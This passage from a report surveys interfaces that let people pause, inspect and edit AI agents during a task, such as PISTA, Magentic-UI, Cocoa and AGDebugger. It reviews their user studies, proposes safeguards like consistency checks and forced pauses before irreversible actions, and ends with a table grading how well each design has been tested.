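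Andre and Degani diagrammed every state the cruise control could be in and every event that moved it from one state to another. Two of the states looked identical to the driver. In one, the cruise control was on but had no set speed, so the car would keep slowing when the driver released the pedal. In the other, the driver was temporarily overriding a set speed of 40, so the car would slow only to that speed. Even a driver who knew all the rules could not have told from the controls which would happen.

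This suggests a test that a program can run. Let *d*(*s*) be what the person sees in state *s*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) the result of taking action *a* in that state. A design is ambiguous if it has two states for which

*d*(*s*₁) = *d*(*s*₂) but *r*(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ *r*(*s*₂, *a*).

Suppose a reviewer changes a booking agent's budget, and the screen says "Paused. Budget: 4,500" above a Resume button. If a purchase request is already waiting, pressing Resume may buy a ticket at the old price limit. If nothing is waiting, pressing it sends the new budget to the model. The reviewer can't tell which will happen because the screen looks the same in both cases. Displaying the waiting request would fix this.

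For the 48 combinations of settings in the earlier example, a program would have to compare 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs for each button, which is trivial for a computer. Real systems have far more states, but even a partial search can be useful. Rosenkrans describes a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins that partially searched a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance and found hidden modes, pilot inputs that were ignored, and unintended side effects.

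This check requires no work from the reviewer, but the developer has to write the model and update it with every release. The check also covers only the software around the language model, not the language model's output.

### Pausing at each step

People who see only an agent's finished work may struggle to find the step that went wrong. PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel, therefore stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, the user sees an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask questions or type a correction for that step alone. If later steps depend on what the user changed, PISTA creates a fork and redoes them there, keeping the old version for comparison.

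*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of PISTA with 16 people, mostly graduate students and the rest financial analysts. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a basic version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarized them. The tasks involved looking up prices, calculating revenue and removing duplicates, and a finance expert had confirmed that they were equally difficult.

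| Average result | PISTA | Basic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The count of problems includes some that the tool flagged, so it does not measure how much better people became at spotting errors. Participants needed fewer prompts with PISTA than with the basic agent, which averaged 4.00, but the paper gives PISTA's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

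Fifteen of the 16 people used the branching feature to redirect the agent, typically three times each, while only six used the view that shows the formulas. People also felt more in control, and 12 felt a stronger sense of ownership of the result.

One participant trusted PISTA more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. People completed about the same share of the work with either agent, so the added trust could easily have been misplaced. Sabouri and colleagues argue that people earned this trust by following each step, but they do not report whether those who trusted a result more were more often right.

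PISTA has branches because five of the eight people in an earlier study hesitated to edit a step when they could not predict how this would affect later ones. With branches, users can try an edit and go back if they dislike the outcome. Branches suit a spreadsheet better than the booking agent, because switching branches cannot undo a purchase.

The drawback is frequent interruption. Participants in the earlier study found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check, so PISTA groups minor operations together.

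### Editing the plan during the run

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets people correct an agent's approach before and during a task. The agent writes a plan in everyday language, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. The user can later pause the agent, change upcoming steps or take over its web browser. After a takeover, the interface shows a reminder to tell the agent what changed.

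In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) watched 12 people supervise three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Ten changed the plan during a run, with mixed success, and three complained that the agent had not incorporated their changes. One of them felt that the agent had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four participants wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, which would require forking the run.

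The interface scored about 75 out of 100 for usability, but only five of the 12 participants said they would like to use it frequently. Some did not act on their doubts. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

Mozannar and colleagues also report a large gain from help during a task, but a language model played the user. Magentic-UI solved 30.3% of a set of research questions alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each one. In 18% of tasks, the agent had no final answer and the simulated user supplied it. These results show that good information can help an agent, but they don't show that people can supply it by editing.

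Cocoa, a tool for scientific researchers, puts the agent's plan in a document. Users can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, and can edit both the plan and the results. If the agent finds 12 papers and two are irrelevant, the user can delete those two before the next step begins. Cocoa then marks the result as edited.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) compared their Cocoa interface with an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. Sixteen researchers used both on questions from their own projects and found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent 34% of the session reading results in Cocoa, compared with 54% in the chat, and spent some of the difference editing. The study did not measure whether Cocoa made their final answers more accurate.

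Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week in their own work. They kept more steps for themselves than in the lab, often the ones that called for judgment. Three wanted to see which information each step was using. The agent was also drawing on other plans in the document, and another researcher did not know whether it was. People can therefore find an agent easy to steer even when the interface hides part of its state.

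### Returning to an earlier message

Two of eight people managed to correct a failing team of agents with AGDebugger, a tool that addresses errors that began long before anyone noticed them. In an earlier study, Epperson and colleagues asked six other people to find the errors in two failed runs, using the full tool for one and a version without the reset function or the overview of different runs for the other. The participants described the errors equally well with both versions, although five preferred the full tool. They spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they tried a first edit.

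The eight people who tried to steer the agents were often unsure whether an edit had worked. After several attempts, one resorted to writing instructions in capital letters. The overview shows each run as a column and lines up the forks, so users can see where two runs diverge. It cannot show whether the edit caused the difference, so Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times.

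Some edits failed because users did not know the agent's limits. The web-browsing agent could carry out only one task per instruction, but some participants told it to visit three websites before replying. An editing screen could state such limits next to the text box.

Two newer tools let people make edits while an agent is working. *AgentGUI* (2026) lets a user rewrite the task description during a run, and the agent reads the new version after finishing its current turn. If the user changes the budget, a purchase in that turn could still go through under the old one. *AgentClick* (2026) adds a review screen to agents that run in a text-only terminal. People can use it to rewrite a plan or an email draft before the agent uses it, and to give a reason for the change.

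### Designs that follow from the failures

A preview of affected entries would show what else depends on a value before the reviewer changes it. PISTA's hesitant early users wanted something like this. The preview relies on recorded dependencies, so an incomplete record would make it misleading. It should also list the entries it could not check, such as free-text notes. The reviewer would have to read those, which could take several minutes in a long run.

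Marking the differences between versions can reveal a typing error or an accidental deletion. PLOVER does this, but nobody has tested the feature separately from the rest of the tool. Sabouri and colleagues recommend showing the rule behind a change, such as one formula, instead of every place it affects, such as 500 highlighted cells. For the booking agent, the interface would show on a single line that the ticket limit falls from 1,150 to 775 euros. The full text should stay one click away, because a summary can hide a stray edit.

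The software could also draft the note that tells the agent what changed. If it builds the note from the marked differences, the note will match the edit, and the reviewer only has to check the wording. In Magentic-UI, users have to remember what they changed and type the note themselves.

Automatic consistency checks look for entries that an edit has made wrong. Cocoa does this for plans by replacing later steps that no longer make sense. It did so 14 times in the lab study, but Feng and colleagues do not report how often it was right. Some participants also wanted to keep the old steps. For amounts, a much simpler check will do. The money already spent plus the most the agent may still spend must not exceed the budget:

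1,400 + 4 × 775 = 4,500, which passes.

1,400 + 4 × 1,150 = 6,000, which fails.

The software could refuse to resume the agent until the reviewer fixes any conflicting entries in its state, such as two different figures for the same budget. This check takes none of the reviewer's time unless it finds a conflict, but it cannot detect a wrong budget that appears in every entry.

The last safeguard is a forced pause before the first irreversible action after an edit. Magentic-UI has a more general version, in which its developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Actions that are always irreversible need the user's approval, those that never are do not, and a language model decides about the rest. Users welcomed this for payments, but half thought it unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Three users also disliked having to approve a plan change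 they had just requested.

Pausing the agent only once after each edit would reduce interruptions. But if a reviewer has lowered the agent's spending limit and the first ticket is cheap enough for both limits, that pause would not help the reviewer check whether the agent follows the new one. The interface should therefore keep pausing until the agent has encountered a fare above the new limit but within the old one.

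### An edit screen for the travel booking

A screen that combines these designs might look like this after the reviewer has typed the new budget:

```
DRAFT EDIT - not active yet              Agent: PAUSED

CHANGES                 NOW        NEW
Total budget            6,000      4,500   your edit
Limit per ticket        1,150        775   recalculated
Plan: 4 more tickets    to 1,150   to 775  recalculated
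Helper: fare search     to 1,150   to 775  recalculated

NOT CHANGED
Usual budget            6,000              used for later trips
Free-text notes         2 notes            please read

ALREADY DONE
2 tickets bought        1,400              matches airline's list

IF YOU RESUME
Waiting purchase        950                over limit: will cancel
Next purchase           will wait for your approval

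NOTE TO AGENT
"The customer lowered the total budget to 4,500 euros today.
Two tickets are booked. Spend at most 775 on each of the
other four."

[ Discard ]    [ Apply, stay paused ]    [ Apply and resume ]
```

The middle button lets the reviewer save the edit and try it in a fork first. The screen is still a lot to read for one changed number, so the software could leave out the sections on derived entries and waiting actions when a small edit has none.

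### How far each design has been tested

In the table, "cockpits only" covers routine airline use and engineering analysis as well as simulator tests. "Untested" means the design does not appear to have had its own test on agents or in cockpits.

| Design | Grade | Evidence so far | Main cost to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at each step, with branches (PISTA) | Tested on agents | Better explanations and shorter prompts, but about the same success | Frequent stops |
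| Editable plan and results (Cocoa) | Tested on agents | Easier to steer; accuracy not measured | Time spent editing |
| Plan changes during a run (Magentic-UI) | Tested on agents | Mixed success among 12 users | Supervision and approvals |
| Reset to an earlier message (AGDebugger) | Tested on agents | Two of eight users reached the right answer | Long reading before the first edit |
| Draft that needs approval | Tested on agents | 23 of 26 PLOVER runs improved, with an expert stepping in; also standard in cockpits | One more step |
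| Marked difference between versions | Tested on agents, only as part of PLOVER | No separate result | Reading the changes |
| Automatic consistency check | Tested on agents, but not for accuracy after a person's edit | Large gains in simulations of agent memory | Little, unless it raises false alarms |
| Check by a second person | Cockpits only | Routine use, but crews still miss errors | A colleague's time |
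| Confirm, activate, monitor, intervene | Cockpits only | Routine use | Attention after the edit |
| Redesigned mode display | Cockpits only | Lower workload in a simulator; understanding not tested | Learning a new display |
| Formal search for confusing states | Cockpits only | Found hidden modes and ignored inputs in a model of a jet's software | None; the developer does the work |
| Preview of affected entries | Untested | Early PISTA users wanted to know what an edit would change | More to read |
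| Software-drafted note to the agent | Untested | Explained updates helped language models in single-question tests | Checking the wording |
| Forced pause before the first irreversible action after an edit | Untested | Magentic-UI users wanted approvals for payments | One or more extra approvals |
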